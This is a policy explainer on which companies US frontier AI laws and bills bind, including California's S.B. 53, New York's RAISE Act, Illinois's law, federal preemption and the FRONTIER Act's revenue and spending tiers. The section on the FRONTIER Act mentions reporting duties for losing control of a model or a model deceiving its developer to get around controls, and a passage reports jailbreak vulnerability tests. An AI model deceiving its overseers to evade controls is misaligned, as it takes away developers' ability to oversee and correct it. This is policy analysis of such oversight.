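# Who US frontier AI rules bind: developers, fine-tuners, cloud providers and users

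## The companies in the AI supply chain and how the law picks among them

Frontier AI rules are the laws, orders and agreements that govern the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In the United States, the binding rules come mostly from the states. Congress has debated several bills but passed none, and the White House has relied on voluntary agreements with companies. Nearly all of these rules address catastrophic risk, which most define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from listed causes such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack carried out with little human control.

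Every frontier AI rule has to specify who must obey it. US lawmakers have mostly bound only the company that trained the model, which is the obvious candidate. But many other companies and people are involved between the making of the chips and the user typing a question, and several of them could make a catastrophe more or less likely. A few drafting choices determine which of them a law binds, and these choices are easier to follow using a single model as an example.

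### From the chips to the user

Suppose a company sets out to train a model with 300 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) on 60 trillion tokens (the word fragments it reads). The company probably does not own enough chips, so it rents computing power from a cloud provider, which federal rules call an infrastructure-as-a-service provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest. The provider supplies the machines and knows who pays for them, but it usually has no part in deciding what they compute.

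The company that trains a model is its original developer. It chooses the design, gathers the data and tests the result. If the training takes more than 10^26 computing operations, most US laws and bills call the model a frontier model and the company a frontier developer. The developer then deploys the model, which in these laws means making it available to third parties. It can keep the parameters on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them as an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify.

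Other companies build on what the developer releases. Some use fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to change what it does. A medical-software firm, for example, might train the model on doctors' notes so that it writes better ones. The result is a derivative, the term for a copy or modified version of an existing model. A rival could instead use distillation, which means asking the model millions of questions and training a smaller one on the answers. This requires no access to the original's parameters. Many other firms leave the model unchanged but write instructions around it, connect it to a database and sell the package as a tutoring app or a legal assistant.

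The business user, such as the hospital that buys the note-writing software, is at the far end of the chain. Laws about the use of AI call such a business a deployer, meaning one that uses an AI system on or for other people. Under a frontier law, however, the hospital does not deploy the model, because it does not offer it to anyone else.

The supply chain also includes contractors and auditors. Contractors write training examples, probe the model for dangerous answers or guard the data centre, sometimes with the same access as staff. Auditors check whether a developer does what its safety documents promise. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed in December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Nvidia is chiefly a chip maker, though it also trains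 models. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) includes a description of the underlying accord as "nonbinding", so a company would not break the law by missing the deadline it promised to meet.

One company can hold several of these roles at once. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, trains its Gemini models and sells products that run on them. A statute that imposes heavy duties on Google as a developer may impose none when it rents computing power to others to train their models.

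### What a company can owe

The most common duty is to publish a safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out the severe harms its models could contribute to, how it tests for them and what it will do if a test goes badly. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a mid-2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine American, European and voluntary schemes. Under all nine, developers are expected to write such a framework, publish it at least in part, assess risks and take steps to reduce them. This agreement is not very surprising, since the large developers already do most of these things and the same companies and experts helped draft many of the nine.

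Incident-reporting rules require the developer to tell a government office when something has gone seriously wrong, typically within 15 days in the state texts that CSIS examined, and within 24 hours if somebody faces imminent death or serious injury. This kind of duty suits whoever hears about the incident first, which may not be the developer, since a hospital using the model may know weeks earlier.

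A know-your-customer duty makes most sense for a cloud provider. It requires a company to identify its customers, and sometimes to report or refuse them, much as banks must. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025, called for federal rules of this kind. The state frontier AI laws enacted so far contain no such rules.

The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill from Adam Schiff, would impose a much heavier duty by requiring approval before an advanced model is released (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 stops well short of this. It told agencies to design a framework for dealing with frontier developers before broad release, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe as voluntary in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government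 Access*.

Last, a law can make a company pay civil penalties or damages. Civil penalties go to the government and punish a breach of the rules, whether or not anyone was hurt, while damages go to the injured. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which Hashim and colleagues call an ambitious liability regime. Damages also affect who should be liable, because a regulator can accept having one party responsible for each model, whereas an injured person will want to sue everyone in the chain who has money.

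### What a company does, how much compute it used, how big it is

US texts pick among these companies with three tests, and they usually combine them.

Under the activity test, most frontier AI laws and bills bind anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun training one, so duties can apply before the model is finished. S.B. 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would also have bound operators of computing clusters and auditors of models. Lawmakers have since dropped most of these additional groups. CSIS reads the California and New York laws as binding only developers, and Illinois's law and a Michigan bill as also binding outside evaluators. The European Union's AI Act extends a little further down the supply chain, placing light transparency duties on fine-tuners.

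The second test is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. It is a total, like the miles on a car's odometer, and says nothing about speed. Few developers publish the figure, but engineers can estimate it from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Only active parameters count because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the rest add almost no computation.

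For the model with 300 billion parameters, all of them active, and 60 trillion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^26

That is 8 percent over the usual threshold. With 270 billion parameters and the same data, the estimate falls to 9.7 × 10^25, and the developer is not covered. The estimate is too rough to settle a case this close, because it covers one pass of ordinary training and leaves out failed runs, trial runs and later stages in which a model is trained on text it has generated. Whether those operations count depends on the wording of each statute.

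If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the run takes 75 million chip-hours, or 50,000 chips for about two months. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it costs $150 million. Lawmakers like training compute as a measure because no company does a run this large by accident. A company also knows its planned compute before training starts, while it may learn what the model can do only afterwards.

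The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110. The order is no longer in force, but CSIS notes that its threshold remains the reference point for most state bills. The EU places its heaviest duties on models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 and around fifteen that exceeded only the EU threshold. The count of three is probably low because it relies on outside estimates of figures that developers don't disclose.

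The third test is the size of the company. California and New York reserve their main duties for large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. California also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. Otherwise, a rich parent could avoid those duties by training its models in a subsidiary with no sales. Michigan's bill, H.B. 4668, instead sets two spending thresholds, more than $5 million in compute on the model itself and more than $100 million on models over the previous twelve months. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested, mentions the number of users as another possible measure. It calls thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and advises lawmakers to keep the power to replace the measure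 as well as adjust the number.

Under rules like California's, a company that fails the activity or compute test is exempt, while one that fails only the size test has a lighter set of duties. In the example of the 300-billion-parameter model, the cloud provider has no duties because it did not train the model, even though it may be the richest company involved and its machines performed every operation. A start-up that trained the model and earns $80 million a year is a frontier developer with the lighter duties, but it would have the full set if it belonged to a large corporate group. The hospital fails the activity test, whatever its size. The medical-software firm is harder to classify because it did some training, though with perhaps a thousandth of the original developer's compute. Its status depends on whether the law adds that developer's operations to the firm's own.

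### Federal preemption

All of this would matter much less if federal law preempted the state laws, meaning it displaced them on the same matter. Congress can preempt state law, and so can an agency using powers Congress gave it. A president acting alone generally cannot, and the past year's fight has been largely about how far the administration can go in displacing state laws without a statute.

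The federal effort to block state AI laws began with a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove on 1 July 2025. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the order's two main measures, a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws and a bar on some federal broadband money for states whose AI laws are "onerous". The order itself cancels no state law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules impliedly preempt laws like Colorado's AI Act to the extent of any conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied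 that the commission has no such authority.

As of late November 2026, neither the task force nor the commission's theory had produced a court ruling. Pressure on the states seems to have had more effect than legal action. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 act with a milder, notice-based one before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In Utah, a Republican's frontier bill died in the state Senate after a letter from the administration, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Other states did not back down. Connecticut's governor, for example, signed a broad AI law despite the industry's request for a veto. The Justice Department was still taking on new state laws in August, when it filed in support of xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ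 sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) describes.

Congress has been moving away from broad preemption of state AI laws. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have blocked for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, concludes that the draft could have displaced the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would have barred new state duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but left states free to regulate deployers and users. In November Trahan published a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", under which any state law more protective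 than the federal one survives. None of the three main federal bills now preempts stronger state laws, a change that Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

The industry's best argument against a federal law that only sets a floor is that a developer sells the same model in fifty states, so the strictest state in effect sets the rule for all of them, and the other forty-nine legislatures have no say in it. The estimate usually cited with this argument is weaker support. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state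 AI laws in general, and the association counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. Laws that bind only a handful of frontier developers can account for very little of the total. On the other side, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a September letter that urged senators to set a strong floor and let states go beyond it.

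Who must obey depends largely on how "developer" is read. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have exempted developers, but not deployers, from new state duties in the three listed areas. If courts had read the word broadly, fine-tuners and product companies could have claimed the exemption, possibly without owing the accompanying federal duties, which covered only those who train models above 10^26 operations. A federal floor removes most of that danger, but somebody must then decide which of two differently built laws is more protective. None of this will be settled in 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, by mid-September, no AI bill from the summer's committee work had reached the House floor. Democrats take control of the House in January.

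### Status of the main measures, early December 2026

In early June, DLA Piper expected Illinois's governor to sign S.B. 315 soon. CSIS, in a survey that runs through June, counts the bill as approved and places the Michigan and Massachusetts bills at earlier stages.

| Measure | Whom it mainly binds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 53 | Frontier developers | In force since January 2026 |
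| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Frontier developers and their auditors | Approved by June 2026 |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Developers and deployers | Repealed; replacement signed May 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Developers and cloud providers, through agency rules | Rescinded January 2025 |
| California S.B. 1047 | Developers, computing clusters, auditors | Vetoed September 2024 |
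| Michigan H.B. 4668 | Developers and auditors | Proposed; pending in June 2026 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Frontier developers | Proposed; pending in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Frontier developers | Proposed July 2026; revised summary November 2026 |
| MONITOR Act (Senate) | Frontier developers | Proposed; before Congress by 4 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act (House) | Frontier developers | Discussion draft by 4 December 2026 |
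| White House accord | Companies that signed | Nonbinding; auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

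## State laws that bind mainly the largest developers

Three states have enacted frontier AI laws, and all three laws target the company that trains the model. Illinois became the third state when Governor JB Pritzker signed S.B. 315 on 6 July 2026, after California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws together as a "de facto national compliance standard".

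Few companies train frontier models, and the three legislatures put most of the duties on the ones with more than $500 million in revenue. This second choice is more contested than the first.

### The case for a narrow scope

California's legislators explained in the opening findings of S.B. 53 that they wanted to alert the public to risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the bill in full in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

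The abilities that lawmakers fear, such as expert help with a biological weapon, are most likely to appear in the most capable models, which have generally been the most expensive to train. A training run just above the threshold costs roughly $150 million, so few companies attempt one, and a small state office can keep track of them. These companies also know the most about the danger. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy says that frontier labs have "the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks", and draws a comparison with the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. The passage appears in *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of S.B. 53.

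Supporters of the bill also addressed its cost. Three advocacy groups sponsored it (Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action), and its author, Senator Scott Wiener, promised that it would "demonstrate that safety does not stifle success". Anthropic, a frontier developer that supported the bill, defended that claim in its letter to the committee, saying that large developers already published safety frameworks and test results, so the law would mostly require what they already did. Without a law, it said, competition might tempt them to cut back. Smaller companies, Anthropic wrote, are "less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since a rule that requires what a company already does costs it little and may cost its rivals more, but that interest doesn't make the argument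 wrong.

In a related 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating frontier AI companies instead of individual models. This approach has considerable merit because many of the hazards come from how a company behaves and exist before it releases anything. A thief can steal a model's parameters during testing, staff can use an unreleased model for months to write code or run experiments, and managers can overrule their safety team to meet a launch date. A rule that applies only at release comes too late for all of these. Companies also replace their models every few months, while their security practices and chains of command last longer, so a regulator who studies the company has less to relearn.

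S.B. 53 is harder to defend in how it chooses which companies to regulate. Compute is a rough proxy for how dangerous a model might be, and revenue is a proxy for how much paperwork its maker can handle. Anthropic's point that small companies are less likely to build powerful models supports the compute test but not the revenue test, because a company that falls below only the revenue threshold has already trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. The only remaining reason to spare that company is the burden of compliance, and a company that can spend $150 million on a training run can probably afford to write down how it manages the risks. The best defence of the revenue test, though a modest one, is that a young company has few people to spare for quarterly filings and must still tell the state when something goes badly wrong.

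The California Report, which S.B. 53's backers often cite, offers little support for the law's revenue test. It described thresholds based on a developer's general properties as "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". It warned that they could miss small companies with influential models, such as China's DeepSeek, and catch huge firms in other industries that were only trying AI out. S.B. 53 avoids the second problem by applying its revenue test only to companies that train frontier models, so an oil company with $100 billion in sales has no duties under the law unless it trains one.

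### Which duties fall on whom under S.B. 53

S.B. 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to do so. The definition includes intention because a very large training run looks much like a smaller one on its first day. A company that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer when the run begins, while one that plans 8 × 10^25 and overshoots becomes one when it passes 10^26. A company that abandons a huge run halfway was probably a frontier developer until it changed its plans, but the text does not settle its status afterwards. The count of operations also includes later fine-tuning by the developer, which matters mostly to companies that modify other companies' models.

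Starting a training run has limited legal consequences for a small company. Its main duty, to publish a transparency report, applies only when it deploys a model. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. A large developer has duties well before deployment, because its safety framework must also cover internal use and the theft of unreleased models.

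| Matter | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Report at release | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, website and a way to make contact | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one; review it yearly; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
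| Internal use of models | No duty | Send the state a summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days; alert an authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Nothing further |
| Public statements | No materially false statement about catastrophic risk | No materially false statement about following the framework |
| Employees | No retaliation against safety staff who report dangers or violations | An anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates |
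| Civil penalty | None in the act | Up to $1 million per violation |

The last row makes most of the middle column harder to enforce. Only a large frontier developer can incur the civil penalty, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A start-up that trains a frontier model and conceals a serious incident has broken the law, but S.B. 53 itself sets no fine for it. The act preserves remedies under other laws, so a prosecutor might be able to use one of those. The employee protections are stronger because a worker can sue any frontier developer for retaliation, whatever its revenue, and the court can award attorney's fees to a worker who wins.

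The penalties on large developers are also light. For a company just over the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Under the vetoed S.B. 1047, a developer whose model caused deaths or other serious harm could have owed up to 10 percent of the model's compute cost for a first offence and 30 percent for a repeat. For a model with $150 million in training compute costs, those maximums would have been $15 million and $45 million. S.B. 53 also lets each large developer write its own framework, then penalises the developer for departing from it. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little, but publication encourages stronger promises because journalists and rivals can compare companies' frameworks.

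The whistleblower rules are also the part of S.B. 53 that comes closest to regulating the company itself. The framework and incident reporting requirements cover only frontier models, while the whistleblower chapter refers to "foundation models", the act's term for general-purpose models of any size. For example, a frontier developer might also make a small model, trained with a hundredth of the threshold compute, and a safety employee might learn that it gives expert help with nerve agents. The developer would not have to file an incident report on the small model, but the employee would still be protected for warning the attorney general about a catastrophic danger from it.

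Summaries of S.B. 53 often get the two tiers wrong. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* applies the requirement for risk-assessment summaries to all frontier developers, but it covers only large ones. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, confine incident reporting to large developers, though it applies to all frontier developers. The CSIS comparison of nine schemes lists a published safety framework among the things expected of developers generally, but California does not require one from small frontier developers. CSIS also gives a 15-day reporting period as typical, but among the three enacted laws only California's allows 15 days, while New York's and Illinois's allow 72 hours. All of these duties on developers under S.B. 53 began on 1 January 2026, and state agencies' yearly reports begin on 1 January 2027.

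### How the bill narrowed

An earlier version of S.B. 53 was broader. It passed the Senate 37 to 0 and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection 10 to 0, but lawmakers then rewrote large parts of it in early September 2025 to address opponents' objections. The committee described the changes a few days later.

The most important change to scope raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Under the earlier text, a company with $300 million in revenue that trains a frontier model would have had the full set of duties. It now has only the short list of duties and faces no civil penalty. The amendments also removed foundation models below the compute threshold, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

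The earlier text of S.B. 53 also let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. S.B. 1047 had gone further, giving a new state board power to update which models it covered. Under the final version of S.B. 53, the Department of Technology studies the definitions each year and makes recommendations, but only the Legislature can change them, by passing another bill.

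Companies near the threshold benefit because an official cannot bring them under the full duties from one year to the next. But legislation is slow. S.B. 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature, and AI developers can release several generations of models in that time.

### Newsom's objection to S.B. 1047

S.B. 1047 would have applied to models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. In his September 2024 veto message, Newsom wrote that regulating only the most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill would have imposed strict standards on large models even for the most basic tasks, regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

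A laboratory could train a model on genetic sequences alone, for a small fraction of the cost of a chatbot, and that model could be better at designing pathogens than any general-purpose system. It would have fallen below S.B. 1047's thresholds, and it falls below S.B. 53's. S.B. 53 also covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so a specialised biology model falls outside the act however much compute is used to train it.

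Some evidence supports the general worry about models below the compute threshold. According to Singer and Phillips-Robins, DeepSeek's latest models in October 2025 fell below it. Yet in tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety training) than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These results show that the models had weaker safeguards, but not that they could help cause a catastrophe, which depends on what they can do once the safeguards fail.

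Defenders of a size-based law can accept nearly all of this and still reply that a rule for large models does not prevent a separate rule for small ones, while a veto leaves both without any. California's legislators took this view in S.B. 53. They found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". If a dangerous ability appears first in the most expensive general-purpose models, reports on those models also give officials some warning of what cheaper models may be able to do a year or two later. This argument is much weaker for specialised models, because their dangerous abilities may not appear first in expensive general-purpose ones.

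The false-security argument also depends on what a law appears to guarantee. S.B. 1047 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so a citizen might have assumed that every released model was acceptably safe. S.B. 53 doesn't support that assumption, because it requires companies to describe their precautions but lets them choose which ones to take. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, endorses mandated transparency as the right starting point, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

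Newsom signed S.B. 53 in September 2025. It kept the 10^26 threshold and added a revenue test, so by his own argument it should create more false security than the bill he vetoed. Most likely, he cared more about how heavy the duties were than about whom they bound, though his veto message put the choice of targets first.

Business groups raised the same objection to S.B. 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet told the committee that the bill "should focus on model risk, not developer size". They cited the California Report's remarks on DeepSeek and the danger of small but malicious models. But DeepSeek falls outside the act because of the compute threshold, so removing the revenue test would not bring it in. The groups also said the bill covered frontier models only if their developer had $500 million in revenue, which overlooks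 the lighter tier. Their general point still holds, but it is a reason to cover more companies, since small developers should owe similar duties if they can be as dangerous as large ones.

Newsom was right that a size-based law misses some dangerous models, but on balance this was a poor reason to reject one. His objection would be much stronger if there were evidence that passing a law for large developers makes legislators less willing to regulate small ones later. So far, New York and Illinois have copied California's thresholds almost word for word, which could mean that the first law shaped how other legislators see the problem, or just that copying is easier than drafting.

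### What the yearly review may change

By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must report for the first time on whether the act's definitions of a frontier model and of the two tiers of developer need changing, and if so, how. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie report on putting S.B. 53 into practice, lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

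The department could recommend changing the number of operations or the revenue figure, or using a different measure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected that better training methods might lower the compute needed to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. Its analysis allows for the department to propose tests based on what a model can do.

The statute's wording, however, favors raising the threshold. The department's task is to make "frontier model" apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and "large frontier developer" apply to "well-resourced" companies. As the biggest training runs grow, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations falls further behind the frontier but remains just as dangerous. If the department followed its instructions literally, it would raise the threshold, and the law would no longer cover that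 model's developer. To lower the threshold, the department would have to argue that a cheap and efficient model is itself at the frontier. That argument would be plausible for a small model that matched the best large ones, but much less plausible for one that was dangerous without matching them.

Under the act, the department must also weigh whether companies can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. A capability test gives no firm answer before training, and outsiders can rarely check a compute figure. Revenue does fairly well on both counts, at least for companies that publish accounts, but is the worst measure of danger. The department must also consider how simple each test is and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers. Together, these factors make a change to the existing threshold more likely than a switch to a different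 measure.

The instruction that could matter most requires the department to align its recommendations with any definition adopted in federal law, as far as the act's purposes allow. If Congress passed a bill with a different threshold, California might adopt that threshold even if the bill did not preempt state law.

### Where New York and Illinois differ

The version of New York's law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined large developers as those that spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million on compute in total. Hochul signed it on condition that lawmakers would amend it, and the amendments became law on 27 March 2026, before the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test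 and deleted a clause that had covered some distilled models. The definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer now match California's almost exactly.

The change of test probably matters most for young companies. A start-up with $2 billion from investors, $200 million in compute spending and no sales would have been a large developer under the first version. Under the amended act it is a small developer and does not face the main civil penalties, which, as in California, apply only to large developers.

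New York differs most clearly in how it treats companies based elsewhere. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers a frontier model only if somebody develops, deploys or operates it at least partly within the state. Companies based elsewhere can easily meet this condition. For example, a French company that trains its model in France and sells access to a bank in Manhattan has deployed the model partly in New York. The revenue test also does not distinguish between American and foreign sales, so a foreign conglomerate with few American customers can still be a large frontier developer.

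The word "operating" may extend the act even further. If a Chinese company publishes an open-weight frontier model and a firm in Buffalo runs it on its own servers, the model is operating in New York, even if its developer has no customer, office or contract there. On a plain reading, the act applies to the Chinese developer, though the state might not be able to collect a penalty from it. Cooley notes that S.B. 53 has no express territorial limit, and that California courts generally presume that state laws do not reach conduct outside the state. New York's text therefore gives prosecutors a firmer basis than California's for pursuing a foreign developer.

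Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must name their main owners, renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The act sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a filed statement, but it never defines "large frontier model". The penalty almost certainly does not apply to a business user that runs someone else's model, because it refers back to a filing requirement that covers only large frontier developers. The office can make rules to implement the act, so it could clarify this.

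New York exempts some university research, but California does not. The RAISE Act does not apply to Empire AI, a public-private research consortium, or to accredited colleges and universities in New York State to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. A university in Boston cannot use the exemption, and neither can a New York university that trains a model for commercial sale. In California, a large research university with a hospital takes in far more than $500 million a year from patients, grants and tuition. If it trained a frontier model, it would appear to have all the duties of a large frontier developer, while an AI start-up with $80 million in sales would have the shorter list of duties. No university is likely to train such a model soon, but the example shows that an institution's or company's total revenue may have little to do with AI.

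The state laws also differ in how they treat government bodies. In New York and Illinois, a frontier developer must be a "person", defined as an individual, a business or another "nongovernmental" organisation. This excludes a federal laboratory, and probably a state university acting as part of the state. S.B. 53's AI chapter uses "person" without defining it.

Illinois otherwise follows the same thresholds. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed after passing its first chamber, describes a frontier developer slightly differently, as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model" with enough computing power. It omits California's phrase about what the developer "intends to use", so a company in the middle of its first very large run could argue that it has not yet used enough compute to count. A court would probably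 reject that argument, because the reference to starting a run would then make little sense.

Illinois uses a filing rule like New York's for foreign developers. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in the state without a current disclosure statement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the whistleblower duties start at the same time, but the safety framework and a yearly outside audit are not required until January 2028. The later date for the framework should make little difference to a company that already publishes one for California, but it matters more to a developer that sells in Illinois and has so far considered itself not covered by California's law.

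## Federal bills and White House rules for frontier developers

No federal statute yet imposes duties on a company because it has trained a frontier model. Members of Congress have proposed several that would, and most follow California in combining a compute threshold with heavier duties for bigger companies. The bills use different size cutoffs, and they would let the government stop the release of a dangerous model, which S.B. 53 does not. The White House asks companies to share models before release and to hire outside auditors, but little law supports either request.

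### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 in July 2026 with five cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer much as the state laws do, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It sorts these developers by their total revenue and total spending on AI development over the previous 36 months.

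| Tier | Revenue in 36 months | AI development spending in 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency report at each release; incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
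| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification body |

The duties are cumulative, so a very large developer has all of them. To move up a tier, a company must meet both a revenue test and a spending test. Revenue of $50 million over 36 months averages about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of California's threshold, so a company's tier depends mostly on its spending. Spending means money paid for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company accounts for it. Chips bought for training therefore seem to count in full when the company pays for them, but the cost of answering customers' questions does not seem to count.

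Some companies would count as large under California law but not under the FRONTIER Act, or vice versa. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that spent $700 million on AI over three years is large under California law but would be in the FRONTIER Act's bottom tier. A company with $30 million in yearly revenue that spent $2 billion on AI over three years would be large under the FRONTIER Act but not under California law.

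In a press release, Rep. Obernolte's office defends the spending test as a way to let "smaller innovators" build technology instead of dealing with red tape. A better argument is that spending shows what a company is trying to build, often years before it has anything to sell. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said the bill focuses on a "handful of companies". This is a fair description of the upper tiers, but the bottom tier has no minimum size.

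The bill also counts affiliates' money, but its definition of an affiliate appears to contain a drafting error. It covers a company that controls another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this includes a parent that owns the developer through a holding company but excludes one that owns it directly. A court might well read the clause to include direct parents, since they are the most obvious case for an affiliate rule.

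### What the tiers would change

The FRONTIER Act has much stronger enforcement for its bottom tier than California does. Under California's S.B. 53, only a large developer can incur the civil penalty. The FRONTIER Act sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for any frontier developer and counts each day as a separate violation. A small developer that concealed the theft of its model for 30 days past the reporting deadline could therefore owe up to $30 million. Developers must report a theft even if no one has been hurt. They must also report losing control of a model, or finding that a model has deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

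A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for what large developers' safety frameworks must cover, such as how the company sets its risk thresholds and protects its models from theft. Only the top tier would have its precautions judged for adequacy, with the verification body assessing whether they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

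Taken literally, this is a lenient standard. Suppose a model brings its users $5 billion in benefits a year and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of contributing to a $100 billion disaster. The expected annual loss is $100 million, a fiftieth of the benefit, so the model passes. The people harmed in the disaster may not be the ones who get most of the benefits.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal to date, partly because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the statute. Verification bodies could then change their methods as the technology changes. The coalition letter that ARI signed in September instead urged senators to let the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory standards. King is right that technical standards in a statute would soon be out of date, but that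 isn't an argument against mandatory standards, because a regulator could set them and revise them each year.

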